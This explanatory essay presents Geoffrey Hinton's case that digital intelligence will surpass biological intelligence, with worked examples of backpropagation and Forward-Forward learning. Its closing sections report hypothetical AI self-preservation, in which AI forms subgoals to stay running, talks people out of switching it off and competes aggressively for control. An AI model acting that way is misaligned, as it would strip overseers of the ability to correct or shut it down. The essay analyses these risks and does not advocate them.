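# Geoffrey Hinton's public arguments that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence

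## What Hinton claims, and the ideas needed to follow him

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has argued since 2023, in lectures, on television and on podcasts, that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence. Digital intelligence means a learned system, such as ChatGPT, that runs on digital hardware, so exact copies of it can run on many machines. Biological intelligence is the intelligence of brains, and each brain's knowledge is tied to one particular body. Hinton's case is more about how the two kinds of system acquire knowledge and pass it on than about how capable either is today.

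People listen to Hinton partly because he helped to build what he now warns about. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The citation, which ACM SIGAI reprinted in *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, credits the three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial ..." (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). He had left Google in May 2023 after ten years there, and CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* that he did so in order to talk about the technology's dangers. He told the American interview programme *Firing Line* in November 2026 that he had also left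 because he was getting old and wanted to watch more Netflix. The Chinese news site 观察者网 translated that conversation as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). In September 2026 he was at the US Capitol to brief senators behind closed doors, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

### The two conclusions

Hinton stated both of his conclusions in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a one-page abstract for a lecture at MIT. The first is that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". The second is that if a digital superintelligence, a system much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, ever wanted to take control, "it is unlikely that we could stop it".

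A reader can accept the first conclusion and reject the second, because a system could be far more intelligent than any person and have no wish to control anything. Hinton's own sentence about control is conditional. He drew from it what he called the most urgent research question in AI, which is how to ensure that such systems never want control.

Extinction is the worst outcome Hinton lists, but people would also lose control if they had to live with the results of decisions made by machines. In the September 2026 remarks that Ma reported, Hinton said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its task required it, and that a system so much smarter than its makers would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

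Hinton makes these claims more firmly on some occasions than on others. In an early interview with his own university, summarised by U of T News in *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he thought that people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, but added, "But maybe not." On television in December 2025 he spoke of "a significant chance they'll take over" (quoted in GZERO Media, 2025). By the *Firing Line* interview he was saying outright that people would not stay in charge of machines much smarter than themselves, because the machines would find a way around any controls. He also said that he had once expected superintelligence to take another ten or twenty years, and that people inside the large technology companies now feared it would arrive within a few.

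His reasons for the first conclusion are technical and hard to judge without knowing what a neural network is and how it learns.

### Networks and weights

A programmer writing ordinary software works out how to solve a problem and then spells out the steps. With a neural network, people write a program that tells the network how to learn from data. Hinton explained in the interview that 观察者网 translated that people know only part of what the network then learns.

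The network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Researchers often call the units neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each unit has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight, which is the connection's strength. To find its activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. Activity in one unit pushes the next unit's activity up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative.

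Units usually come in layers. Input units receive the data, such as pixel brightness or pieces of text coded as numbers, and output units give the answer. Between them are hidden units, and nobody specifies what these should stand for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

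A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. If the weights change while the units and connections stay the same, the network will give different answers. This is true of both a toy network with two weights and a large language model, which is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then train further to answer and act. A complete list of the weights, together with the network's layout, is therefore enough to reproduce everything the network has learned.

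### Backpropagation by hand

A network learns when its weights change in a way that improves its answers. Finding such a change means working out, for each weight, whether the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a little, and how fast. The result for a single weight is a slope, and the list of slopes for all the weights is the gradient.

One way to find the gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, note the change in the error, and repeat for each weight. With a billion weights, a single round of corrections would take a billion runs. Backpropagation finds the whole gradient with one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) set out the method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and their formulas can be illustrated with a chain of three units, with one input, one hidden unit and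 one output.

In this invented example, the input is 2, the weight from the input to the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is −1. The correct output is 1. The hidden and output units each put their total input x through the curve y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In the **forward pass**, the hidden unit receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which the curve turns into an activity of 0.731. The output unit receives 0.731 × (−1) = −0.731, which the curve turns into 0.325.

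The network produced 0.325 when it should have produced 1. Rumelhart and colleagues measure the error as half the square of the difference, which is ½ × (0.325 − 1)² = 0.228.

**Backward pass.** The calculation starts at the output and works back.

- The slope of the error with respect to the output's activity is simply the difference, 0.325 − 1 = −0.675. The minus sign means that a higher output would give a lower error.
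- The curve has a slope of its own, y × (1 − y), which here is 0.325 × 0.675 = 0.219. Multiplying the two gives −0.675 × 0.219 = −0.148, the slope with respect to the output unit's total input.
- That total input was the hidden activity times the second weight. The slope for the second weight is therefore −0.148 × 0.731 = −0.108.
- By the same reasoning, the slope for the hidden unit's activity is −0.148 × (−1) = 0.148.
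- Now the curve at the hidden unit: 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, and 0.148 × 0.197 = 0.029. Multiplying by the input, 2, gives the slope for the first weight, 0.058.

The gradient is the pair 0.058 and −0.108. Raising the second weight by 0.01, for instance, would lower the error by about 0.001.

**Update.** Each new weight is the old weight minus its slope times a step size. With a step size of 1 (large networks need much smaller steps), the first weight becomes 0.5 − 0.058 = 0.442, and the second becomes −1 + 0.108 = −0.892. Running the same input forwards again shows whether the change helped.

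| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.500 | 0.442 |
| Second weight | −1.000 | −0.892 |
| Hidden unit's activity | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| Output (should be 1) | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Error | 0.228 | 0.213 |

The error has dropped slightly, and the two weights moved in opposite directions. The hidden unit was lowering the output through a negative connection, so making the unit less active and making the connection less negative both helped. The first weight doesn't connect directly to the output, so calculating its correction required the value of the second weight. A computer can do this easily, but one of the disputes about Hinton's argument is whether a brain could do anything similar.

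A real network requires only two more steps. When a hidden unit feeds several others, the slopes that come back along its outgoing connections are added together. The slopes from different training examples are also added together, so that one update can reflect all of them. The sum is the same whichever machine computes each part, and Hinton's claim about copies pooling what they learn relies on this.

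After enough updates, the hidden units can come to represent something useful. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network six input units, each either on or off, and trained it to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence of symmetry, so a network with inputs connected straight to the output cannot solve the problem. A network with two hidden units solved it after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit ended up with weights of equal size and opposite sign at mirrored positions, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero, both hidden units stayed off, and the output unit came on. The sizes of the weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern could cancel to zero. The researchers had supplied the examples, the layout and the rule for changing weights, but had not designed this solution.

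Going downhill in small steps does not guarantee the best set of weights, since the network could settle in a dip that is not the lowest. Rumelhart and colleagues found that their networks very rarely got stuck in a dip much worse than the lowest, and that adding a few more connections opened paths around the barriers.

### Training and deployment

The worked example describes training, the period in which the weights change. Deployment is the later use of the model, normally with its weights fixed. A deployed model runs only the forward pass. It has no correct answer to compare its output with, so it computes no error and makes no update.

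This is easy to miss because a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation. If you tell it that it has your name wrong, it will get the name right for the rest of the conversation, because your earlier messages are part of its input. Its weights don't change, so the correction has no effect on a conversation that someone else starts a minute later. The developer may collect conversations and train a later version on them, but that is another round of training.

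A model whose weights are fixed can still do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from further training after the first stage and from giving models extra computing power when they are used, which lets them work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Developers freeze a model's weights partly to save computing, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) puts more emphasis on the checks tied to a released model. After release, a model file accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer cover the model in use if its weights change. The same paper looks for a way to let a released model keep learning without altering the file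 that everyone relies on. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen. The boundary between training and deployment is therefore an engineering choice, and researchers are trying to loosen it.

Some of Hinton's claims are about training, and others are about systems already in use. He is describing training when he says that thousands of copies can look at different data and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes, and also when he compares backpropagation with the brain's way of learning. A million deployed copies of a chatbot share nothing in this way while they talk to people. His fear that a superior system could talk people out of switching it off is about a system already in use, and would apply even if its weights never changed again.

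### Digital and analog hardware

A digital computer treats each signal in its circuits as either a 0 or a 1 and ignores small deviations. Two chips with slightly different physical properties can therefore run the same program with the same weights, and a model can move from one to the other with its knowledge intact. Hinton wrote in his abstract that this requires high energy use and precise fabrication.

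An analog computer does arithmetic with physical quantities. For example, an electrical component can store a weight as its conductance, meaning how easily it lets current through. A voltage representing a unit's activity then produces a current equal to the activity times the weight, and when several such components feed into one wire, their currents add up automatically. This can take very little power. But no two components are exactly alike, and a system that learns on such hardware can come to depend on the quirks of its own chip, so its weights would be of little use on another. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Another machine can still learn to mimic the first one's outputs, roughly as a pupil learns from a teacher, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

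## Hinton's search for the brain's way of learning, and his reversal in 2023

Hinton became interested in analog hardware because brains compute in a similar way and use very little power. For about fifty years he had built artificial networks to find out how the brain learns, and he had assumed that machines would get better as they became more like brains. He gave up that assumption in early 2023, and his public warnings began a few months later.

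### Networks as models of the brain

Hinton's interest in how the brain learns began in high school, according to WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, when a friend told him about holograms and the idea that the brain spreads each memory across the whole brain. He later studied experimental psychology at Cambridge. According to mindrevolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he turned to computers because he thought they might offer a way to model brains. Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) describes him as a young researcher drawing networks in notebooks and asking how a few hundred artificial neurons could store a concept, and how they would revise it if it proved wrong. He thought the project might take another century.

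Wright interviewed Hinton for *The Wilson Quarterly* in 1983. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls that most AI researchers at the time wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols according to rules, much as a mathematician does. Hinton told him that true artificial intelligence would come from networks loosely modelled on the brain, with many units working at the same time. Hinton often says he only wanted to understand the brain, but he was already recommending brain-like networks as the way to build intelligent machines. Copying the brain more closely is a sensible way to improve a machine if the brain is the best intelligence anyone knows of.

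His main proposal at that time was the Boltzmann machine, which he devised with Terrence Sejnowski and which the Nobel committee later singled out. Its units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on the weighted input from their neighbours. Learning has two phases. First the data fix the states of some units, the other units settle, and each connection keeps count of how often the two units at its ends are on together. Then the network runs freely without data, and each connection counts again. The rule for changing a weight is

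change in weight = step size × (share of time both units are on with data − share of time both are on without data).

If two units are on together 60% of the time with data and 45% without, the weight between them rises by 0.15 times the step size. This rule appeals to people interested in brains because each connection changes based only on the activity of the two units it joins, which is about all the information that could be available at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Hinton compared the free-running phase to dreaming. Learning is very slow because the network has to settle for a long time in both phases before the counts are useful.

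Backpropagation was far faster, but Hinton doubted from the start that brains use it. In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged that the procedure, as it then stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. In a 2007 talk, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton suggested how neurons might do something close to it. Connections from higher layers would push a neuron's activity towards a value that suited those layers better. The speed and direction of this change would represent the gradient that backpropagation calculates. To learn, a synapse would only have to multiply the incoming activity by the rate at which the receiving neuron's activity was changing. Experimenters had already found synapses that strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, roughly as this rule predicts.

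Meanwhile, ordinary backpropagation began to succeed without being made more biological. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever used it to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that did much better than existing systems. Google then paid $44 million for the company the three had formed. Hinton still had doubts. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation, and that researchers should throw it all away and start again. One of his reasons was that people clearly learn without anyone labelling all their data.

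Hinton was by then working on capsules, which he meant as a better account of how people see objects. A capsule is a small group of units that together describe one thing in an image. The strength of the group's response indicates whether the thing is there, and the pattern of the group's activity gives properties such as position and tilt. A capsule for a nose and a capsule for a mouth each predict where the face should be, and the capsule for the face switches on if the predictions agree. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published a working version in 2017. They still trained it with backpropagation, so only the layout of the network was new.

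GLOM, which Hinton described in 2021, addresses the related puzzle of how people see a scene as wholes made of parts. The parts differ from one scene to the next, yet the brain cannot rewire itself for each one. In GLOM each small patch of the image has its own description at several levels, such as nostril, nose and face. Neighbouring patches exchange information until those on the same nose share one description of the nose, and those on the same face share one description of the face. These islands of agreement mark out the parts and wholes. Hinton said in the paper that GLOM was an idea and not a working system.

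### The Forward-Forward algorithm

In his December 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hinton presented a new learning rule, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass of backpropagation with a second forward pass. Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022) lists his two aims as a better explanation of how the brain's cortex learns and a way to train networks on hardware that uses little energy. The report also names Boltzmann machines as one inspiration, and their two learning phases clearly resemble the algorithm's two forward passes.

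Each layer of the network changes its weights to respond more strongly to real data in the **positive pass** and more weakly to false data in the **negative pass**. Without the negative pass, a layer could succeed by responding strongly to everything.

For labelled images, Hinton wrote the label into the first ten pixels. A positive example is a handwritten 7 with the label 7, and a negative example is the same image with a wrong label, such as 3. As *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains, the two kinds of example differ only in the label, so a layer learns to ignore image features unrelated to the label.

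The strength of a layer's response is its **goodness**, the sum of the squares of its units' activities. Subtracting a threshold and putting the result through the same curve as in the earlier worked example gives the probability that the data are real:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(goodness − threshold))).

Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) note in *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* that Hinton's code sets the threshold equal to the number of units. A hypothetical layer of three units would therefore have a threshold of 3.

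| | Positive pass | Negative pass |
|---|---|---|
| Activities of the three units | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.4, 0.9, 1.3 |
| Goodness | 3.50 | 4.46 |
| Goodness minus threshold | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| Probability that the data are real | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Distance from the right answer | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The layer gets the comparison the wrong way round, because it responds more strongly to the false example. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the error as −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. If a unit's activity is simply its total input whenever that is above zero, the slope works out so that each weight changes by

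step size × distance from the right answer × 2 × activity of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit,

upwards in the positive pass and downwards in the negative pass. Suppose the sending unit has an activity of 0.5 both times, the receiving unit is the first of the three, and the step size is 0.01. The weight rises by 0.004 after the positive pass and falls by 0.011 after the negative one. The net effect is to make the layer respond less, which is right, because its worse mistake was to respond so strongly to false data.

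This rule uses only information available within the layer, and none from the layers above it. In the three-unit chain worked through earlier, by contrast, the correction for the first weight depended on the value of the second. The rule also does not require an exact description of what happens between one layer and the next, which makes it attractive for analog chips.

If the first layer has learned to respond strongly to real data, the second could identify real data from the strength of that response alone, and would learn nothing new. Hinton therefore rescales each layer's activities to a standard overall size before passing them on. The next layer receives only the relative activity of the units, so it has to find new evidence in that pattern.

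To classify a new picture, the network runs once with each of the ten possible labels and picks the label with the highest total goodness across all layers except the first. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of labels.

### How well it worked

Hinton first tested the algorithm on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) reports that his network of four layers with 2,000 units each had a test error of 1.36%, against 1.4% for a comparable network trained with backpropagation. A replication in the same paper had an error of 1.37%. The paper also reports that the usual settings did not work and that the choice of threshold mattered a lot. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 10 improved performance by about 8% but made learning much slower.

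CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is harder. Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, puts the original Forward-Forward algorithm's accuracy at roughly 54 to 59%, while Hinton's similar networks trained with backpropagation got 61 to 63%. Synced called the results competitive, but both methods used a network layout that is poor for photographs. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, do much better when trained with backpropagation. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, puts the original algorithm about 35 percentage points behind them.

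Hinton wrote in the paper that Forward-Forward is somewhat slower than backpropagation and does not generalise quite as well on several of the toy problems he tried, so it is unlikely to replace backpropagation where power is not an issue.

Four years of further work have supported him. When Scodellaro and colleagues trained the same six-layer convolutional network with each method on CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 85.4% and Forward-Forward at best 68.6%. With a simpler way of writing labels into the pictures, Forward-Forward reached only 60.9%, because the network learned to detect the label pattern and relied less on the photograph. Chen's heavily modified version classified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a matched network trained with backpropagation scored 2.4 points higher than a close variant of it, and 5.9 points higher on a similar set with a hundred classes. On larger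 photographs, also in a hundred classes, Chen's version reached only 49.4%, while a different network trained with backpropagation had reached 75.6% several years earlier. Chen's version also used more memory than backpropagation on an ordinary 8-gigabyte graphics card, although saving memory is one of the usual arguments for Forward-Forward.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the gap grows with depth. First, all the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layer below it changes. Second, in deep networks, the layers' responses to different inputs become more and more alike, so later layers have less information to learn from. Backpropagation avoids both problems because it trains every layer towards the same goal and gives each layer its own correction for each example. The proof for the first explanation only sets an upper limit on the damage, but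 an experiment showed learning stall as predicted.

Yousefiramandi tested a different possible cause. Some versions of the algorithm add up goodness across layers, so once the early layers have separated real examples from false ones, the later layers have almost nothing left to correct. Fixing this made the deepest part of one network up to 45 times better at separating right labels from wrong ones, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

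### The change of mind

At the end of 2022, Hinton was still looking for a more brain-like way to learn. He argued in the keynote that future computers should abandon the separation of software from hardware, even though that separation allows a program to move between machines. Synced reported that he hoped this would mean networks with a trillion weights could one day run on a few watts.

Within about three months, he saw that trade very differently. Time (2023) dates the change to a "slow eureka moment" during February 2023, when he realised that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already" and only had to grow larger. In early May, when his departure from Google became public, he told *MIT Technology Review*, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Hamilton (2023), *‘Godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*). The same week, he told a British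 magazine that brains had seemed better to him "for 49 of the 50 years" he had worked on the subject (Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*).

Hinton's work on analog hardware was one cause of his reversal. In an interview excerpted by nbaradar, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that he had been trying at Google to design analog language models that would use much less power, and that this was how he "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital". In a lecture at Oxford in early 2024, he said he had never got the analog approach to work. The failure mattered partly because digital systems still had the best known learning method. The attempt also made him consider what an analog machine would lose, above all the ability to pool weight changes, which works only between identical copies.

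Hinton had known about this kind of pooling for years, but he now gave it far more weight. In 2012, Google had described a system for training one network across many machines, and Hinton had worked there since 2013.

The performance of language models was another cause, and Hinton's most frequent example is a model explaining jokes. Lazarus quotes him as saying that PaLM, a large language model built by Google, "could explain why a joke was funny. That shocked me." But Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, eight months before the keynote. This ability may have influenced him, though it cannot fully explain a change that came in February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, the model that followed the first ChatGPT, only in March, so it probably strengthened a view he had already reached. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*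 reports that by May he was saying at a conference that such models had far fewer connections than a brain and yet knew a thousand times as much as any one person.

A second joke is easy to confuse with the first. Rothman writes that Hinton answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT explained the suggestion of fake news and, once Hinton pointed to the space in "oxy moron", the reference to the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished, but by Rothman's account he was already giving interviews about the danger by then.

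Wright's return to his 1983 interview helps explain why language in particular could affect Hinton so strongly, even though he had backed neural networks all along. In 1983 Wright assumed, as most people in AI did, that someone would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Later large language models had no built-in dictionary and learned to represent meaning while learning to predict the next word. Hinton had seen at least part of this by 2018, when he said in a lecture that systems with no built-in linguistic knowledge worked much better. Wright doubts that even Hinton had the whole picture in 1983, and Hinton has never claimed that he did. He expected the work to take a century, so he had no reason to worry about where it would lead.

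### How his account has changed

The date of Hinton's reversal is fairly certain, because he took opposite positions in his keynote of December 2022 and his interviews of May 2023, all of which are public. The causes are less certain, because the account of them relies on his own memory, and he has not always given them the same weight.

In the 2023 accounts, the joke and the pooling of knowledge usually appear together. Hinton gave both at a public conversation in Toronto later that year, where he said that people exchange information a sentence at a time while copies of a network exchange gigabytes (Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*). The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* also gives two reasons for his reversal, the rapid progress of ChatGPT and PaLM and the advantages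 of copying. On the *Big Technology* podcast, recorded after his Nobel Prize, he described the turning point as a sudden realisation about copies. He had always believed that making digital systems more like the brain would make them smarter, and then saw that they had something "much better than our brains" (CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). *Time* had reported a slow realisation spread over a month. Perhaps both accounts are true, but the later one is tidier, as often happens when a story is retold many times.

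His reasons for leaving Google had also become simpler by the time of the *Firing Line* interview. In May 2023 he told Lazarus that technical work was getting harder at 75 and that anyone employed by a company censors himself. Although he is popularly seen as a whistleblower, he also said he wanted to describe how responsibly Google had behaved, which would be more credible from outside the company.

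Hinton has also grown more confident in the claim. In May 2023 he said that digital intelligence was "comparable in intelligence now. Not as good, but getting there". By November he had concluded that it "might already be as good as us", as he put it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Part of that added confidence is reasonable, since the models have improved enormously since then. But neither better models nor the failure of his own search shows how the brain learns. Forward-Forward performed worse than backpropagation, and capsules and GLOM never replaced ordinary networks. That could be because digital machines have a better way of learning, or because nobody has yet found out how the brain does it.

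## Hinton's argument in its full form

Hinton explained his change of mind in a lecture that he has been revising ever since. He gave it at Cambridge in May 2023 as "Two Paths to Intelligence", and that autumn in Toronto and at MIT as "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?". In February 2024 he gave it at Oxford as the annual Romanes Lecture. By 2026 he was calling it "Living with Alien Beings". Viking plans to publish a book-length version, Hinton and Barss's *Smarter Than Us*, on 26 January 2027.

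Hinton usually has time only for his conclusions in an interview, but when he has an hour he can give his reasons. He doesn't number them, but they amount to four premises about how machines learn, which lead to a first conclusion, and two about how superior machines would behave, which lead to a second.

### Why digital systems would surpass people

1. *Copies can run anywhere.* A model's knowledge doesn't depend on one piece of hardware. Someone could destroy every computer running a model, build new ones years later, load the stored weights and have the same model again. Hinton calls such a model immortal. At Queen's University in Canada in January 2026, according to nbaradar's summary, he said that many churches claim they can do resurrection, "but we can actually do it". A brain's knowledge dies with the brain.

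2. *Copies can pool what they learn.* Hinton calls the averaging of weight changes "very democratic" in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information. At Queen's he put an ordinary sentence at about 100 bits. On those figures, one round of averaging moves ten billion times as much information as one sentence. He asked the audience to imagine a thousand students who each take a different course and keep averaging their weights, so that after a few years all of them know all thousand courses.

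Machines that are not identical have to use distillation to share what they have learned, which means one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Hinton thinks even this works better than human teaching. A language model can give the network learning from it a probability for each of about 32,000 possible next pieces of text, and even the small probabilities are informative. For example, if a network shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a higher probability than "carrot", the network imitating it learns that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot, as well as learning the right answer.

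3. *Backpropagation packs knowledge well.* In his abstracts Hinton wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware", meaning that it keeps working well as networks grow. This compares it with methods that people have invented for analog machines. It doesn't compare it with the brain's own method, which nobody has found. To reach the brain, Hinton needs the comparison he was already making in May 2023, that language models have far fewer connections than a brain and yet know a thousand times as much as any one person. If that is right, backpropagation gets more knowledge into each connection than the brain does.

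4. *The models understand what they say.* Without this, the other premises might show only that machines can store a great deal of text. Hinton's evidence starts with a tiny language model he built in 1985, which he described in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. There were two rival theories of what a word means. On one, the meaning is a set of features, and on the other it lies in how the word relates to other words in sentences. Hinton's network turned each word into features and let the features of the words so far predict those of the next word. Whenever it predicted wrongly, the error served to improve both the features and the way they interacted. The network stored no sentences, but it could correctly complete sentences it had never seen. Hinton regards today's large language models as its descendants and as "by far the best model we have of how people understand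 language".

From these premises he concludes that digital systems will surpass people, though his abstracts hedge this with "probably" and "may".

### What he concedes to brains

Brains use far less energy than digital computers, as Hinton says in every full version of the argument. According to nbaradar, he told the Queen's audience that a digital multiplication takes roughly 256 times as many single-bit operations as the analog equivalent. The figure fits the multiplication of two 16-bit numbers, because each bit of one is multiplied by each bit of the other, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 operations.

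Brains also don't need the precisely made parts that digital hardware needs. Hinton presents the choice as trading immortality for "energy efficiency and ease of fabrication."

The concession barely weakens his first conclusion, since a machine can use a lot of energy and still be more intelligent than a person. But energy limits how many copies anyone can run, and so how much of what they learn the copies can pool.

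### Why people might lose control

5. *Superior systems will form subgoals.* A subgoal is an aim that a system adopts because it helps to reach another aim. Almost any task is easier for a system that keeps running and has more control over its surroundings, so a capable agent could arrive at both aims whatever its task. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Hinton said that AI agents will want to stay in existence and to carry out the tasks people give them. No villain is necessary. In September 2026 Ma quoted him as warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

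6. *They will be persuasive.* An off switch needs a person in charge of it, and a system that can talk to that person doesn't need hands. On *Firing Line* in November 2026, as 观察者网 translated it, Hinton put current AI at roughly the human level in persuasion and expected superintelligence to be far above it. At Queen's he pointed to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as proof that someone can invade a building by talking to other people. In Shanghai he compared the people in charge to three-year-olds dealing with adults (TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Delivers Speech at WAIC in Shanghai*).

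His second conclusion is that people may be unable to keep control of systems that surpass them.

In the Romanes Lecture, Hinton gave another reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, reports his argument that superintelligences would compete with one another, that those with the most resources would become the smartest, and that competition would therefore favour the aggressive ones. This seems to conflict with a more hopeful remark in the same lecture, where Hinton said that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve (University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024)). Both could be true if digital systems start without the aggression that evolution gave people but acquire some once they have to compete, in which case the hopeful remark would apply only until then.

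### Which conclusion needs which premise

| Premise | Digital systems will surpass people | Control may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copies can run anywhere | Needed for pooling | Makes a system harder to destroy |
| Copies can pool what they learn | One of two main supports | Matters only through the first conclusion |
| Backpropagation packs knowledge well | The other main support | Matters only through the first conclusion |
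| The models understand | Needed, if surpassing people means more than storing facts | Skill is enough |
| They will form subgoals | Not needed | The main source of a motive |
| They will be persuasive | Not needed | One means among several |

Hinton's first conclusion could still hold if either of its two main supporting claims failed, but it would be hard to defend if both did. Suppose the brain has the better learning method, and a person learns a hundred times as much as a single copy of a model does from the same amount of experience. Ten thousand copies with different experiences could still end up with a hundred times what the person learned, provided that averaging loses little and the experiences don't overlap much. If pooling failed instead, Hinton could still rely on the claim that backpropagation gets more knowledge into each connection.

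In his abstracts, Hinton also moves from knowing more to being more intelligent in a single sentence, though a person with an enormous memory isn't necessarily good at solving new problems. He has to assume that a system that acquires knowledge so well will also learn to use it. The premise about understanding gives this assumption some support, because completing an unfamiliar sentence takes more than recall, but it is far from showing that such a system would outthink people at everything.

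The second conclusion requires a motive and a means as well as superiority, so a superior system with no motive would support only the first. Hinton mainly attributes the motive to subgoals, but it could also come from competition or from a person who gave the system a hostile goal. Persuasion is the means he describes most often, but not the only one. On *Firing Line* he said that a superintelligence could destroy people in countless ways, mentioned engineered viruses as an obvious one, and declined to speculate about the rest. An off switch that no one could be talked out of using would therefore address his persuasion example but leave other means available.

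Conversely, a system could be worse than people at many things and still be hard to control if it were good enough at persuasion or at breaking into computers. Hinton doesn't argue this way, because he fears machines that are superior in general. Still, refuting his first conclusion would not by itself show that people are safe.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Cambridge abstract, which appears in Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), stops at the first conclusion and doesn't mention a takeover. In it, Hinton also promised to describe a learning algorithm for analog hardware, presumably Forward-Forward, which he had presented five months earlier. By the autumn he had cut that promise and added immortality, the remark about religion and war, and the warning about control. His opinion probably hadn't changed much in between, since he was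 already giving interviews about the danger in May. In Toronto he went further than his abstract and said, "My guess is that they will take over", adding that he hoped he was wrong (University of Toronto).

Hinton has moved the question of whether chatbots understand language to the front of his argument. The Cambridge, Toronto and MIT abstracts don't mention it, although he discussed it in Toronto and had opened with it in a keynote to computational linguists in July 2023 (Hinton (2023), in *Plenary*). It took up the first half of the Bristol abstract in June 2025. The new order makes sense for a general audience, because people who think a chatbot only shuffles words have little reason to care how fast its copies can share what they learn.

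Backpropagation has become less prominent in Hinton's argument. The Bristol abstract lists "two huge advantages over us" for digital systems, immortality and pooling, and leaves backpropagation out. This suggests that he no longer thinks the argument needs it, but an abstract is short, so the omission doesn't prove that he has given up the claim. Hinton also became more careful about how much pooling explains. In 2023 he wrote that pooling "is why" chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and at Bristol he called it "one reason". But his figure for pooling's advantage rose from "millions of times" more efficient at Bristol to "billions of times" at Queen's seven months later.

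Hinton used the phrase "alien beings" in the Bristol abstract and in the titles of his 2026 lectures. He used it again in October 2026, when he answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). On *Firing Line* he said this idea was what the public least understood. The phrase adds no premise to his argument, and it can mislead, because Hinton thinks these beings understand language "in much the same way as we do". They are alien in that they can be copied and can merge what they know.

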